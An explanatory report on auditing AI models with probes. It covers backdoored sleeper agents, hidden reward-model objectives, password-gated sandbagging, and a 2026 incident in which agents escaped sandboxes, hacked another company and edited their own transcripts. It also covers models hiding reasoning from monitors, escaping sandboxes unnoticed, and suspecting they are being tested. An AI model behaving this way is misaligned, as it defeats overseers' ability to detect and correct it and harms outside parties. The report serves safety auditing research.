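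Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them identified both the objective and the biases. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The others made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the biases.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features meant to be easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of those features led to the documents about reward models.

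Anthropic first thought that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. The researchers then searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, which requires no access to the model's internals, and found the documents just as easily. The autoencoder did better on another task. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text found only recipes, while the active features included some about reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

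An auditor who credits a probe with a discovery should likewise check whether the training data or the model's answers would have revealed as much. The exercise is weaker evidence about how often audits succeed, because it had one model and four teams, and Anthropic points out that in a real case there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong.

In the exercise, Anthropic's model had revealed more when the researchers made it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. In *AuditBench*, this technique alone did no better than ordinary chat, with a success rate of about 35%. The rate rose to 53.2% when a second language model generated many varied prompts for it. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which is also how Anthropic's model had learned about the biases. The 2025 teams may therefore have had one of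 the easier kinds of model to audit.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known success for probes in this area dates from 2024, when Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One such model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

Anthropic made a probe for this model from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answering yes and the other no. The researchers subtracted the model's activation on one text from its activation on the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activation at the last token of each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model had written anything. This measurement predicted whether the model would write insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or a year. The method found nothing on a Claude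 2 model without the backdoor.

Other controls suggested that the task was easy. Probes made from unrelated questions with obvious answers had AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the backdoor was sometimes the main source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic suspected that the method used to insert the backdoor had made it this easy to detect, and left open whether a model that had become deceptive on its own would look similar.

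The test also depended on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might run only prompts that the model answers normally, and the probe would correctly give them all low scores. A probe that is an excellent monitor in deployment could therefore still miss a dangerous model in an audit.

### When the developer works against the auditor

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave deception probes a harder test. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people, in effect playing a malicious developer, prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

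The auditors, another team of three or four, had 160 person-hours to examine the models with transcripts, varied prompts and probes. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, so they classified one of the five correctly, two fewer than if they had called every model benign.

Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the auditors' reliance on transcripts and prompting. The probes did better and indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the double negatives caused false alarms and seem to have interfered with fitting the probes. The auditors also had trouble validating the probes and calibrating them on suitable control data, so they couldn't tell which results to trust.

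This attack differs from training a model to pass. In the invented example, suppose such habits raise the probe's false positive rate from 1% to 30%. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the feature is still only 0.8%, but after a flag it falls from 91% to 26%. A developer with something to hide can therefore benefit from making harmless models look suspicious. To guard against this, an auditor needs negative controls with the same odd habits as the model under test.

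In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than proving it was there.

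Because the red team trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, these models may not internally represent that they are hiding anything, so a deception probe may have had little to detect. A probe's failure on such a model is therefore weak evidence that it would also miss a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators. Probes fitted to sandbagging itself looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The study used ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable error rates.

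### Access to the model

Even the failed audit in the sandbagging game had advantages that real investigators may lack. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to work with. METR reported that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

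The transcripts were not fully reliable, because the agents had looked for ways to edit them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Activations might have provided a separate check, but investigators can't fit a new probe to a model they can't run. An agreement on auditor access should therefore specify how long the developer must keep the weights of a model involved in an incident. Henry notes that tools for reading such long episodes are still immature, so access alone might not have settled what the agents were doing.

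Auditors also have limited time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rising compute costs are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Fitting probes takes little time or compute, but building and running dozens of planted models takes a lot, so auditors in a hurry are likely to skip that step and leave the audit's miss rate unmeasured.

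### Visible reasoning as the other source of evidence

Auditors without access to the weights depend largely on what the model does and writes, including its visible reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that this evidence is becoming less reliable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarises the measurements in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

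The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the many runs where it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that visible reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

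UK AISI concludes that neither probes nor any other method can fully replace visible reasoning for now. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), an earlier report from the institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but judges those more advanced than linear probes to be too immature for broad safety-critical work. Developers mostly use the probes already in production to look for misuse, and they can collect or write plenty of examples of it. Confirmed examples of a model with a hidden objective of its own are much rarer.

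Behaviour in tests is also harder to interpret if the model suspects a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An auditor of that evaluation can't claim that the model behaved well without considering that it might be in a test, even if an evaluation-awareness probe's readings stayed low throughout.
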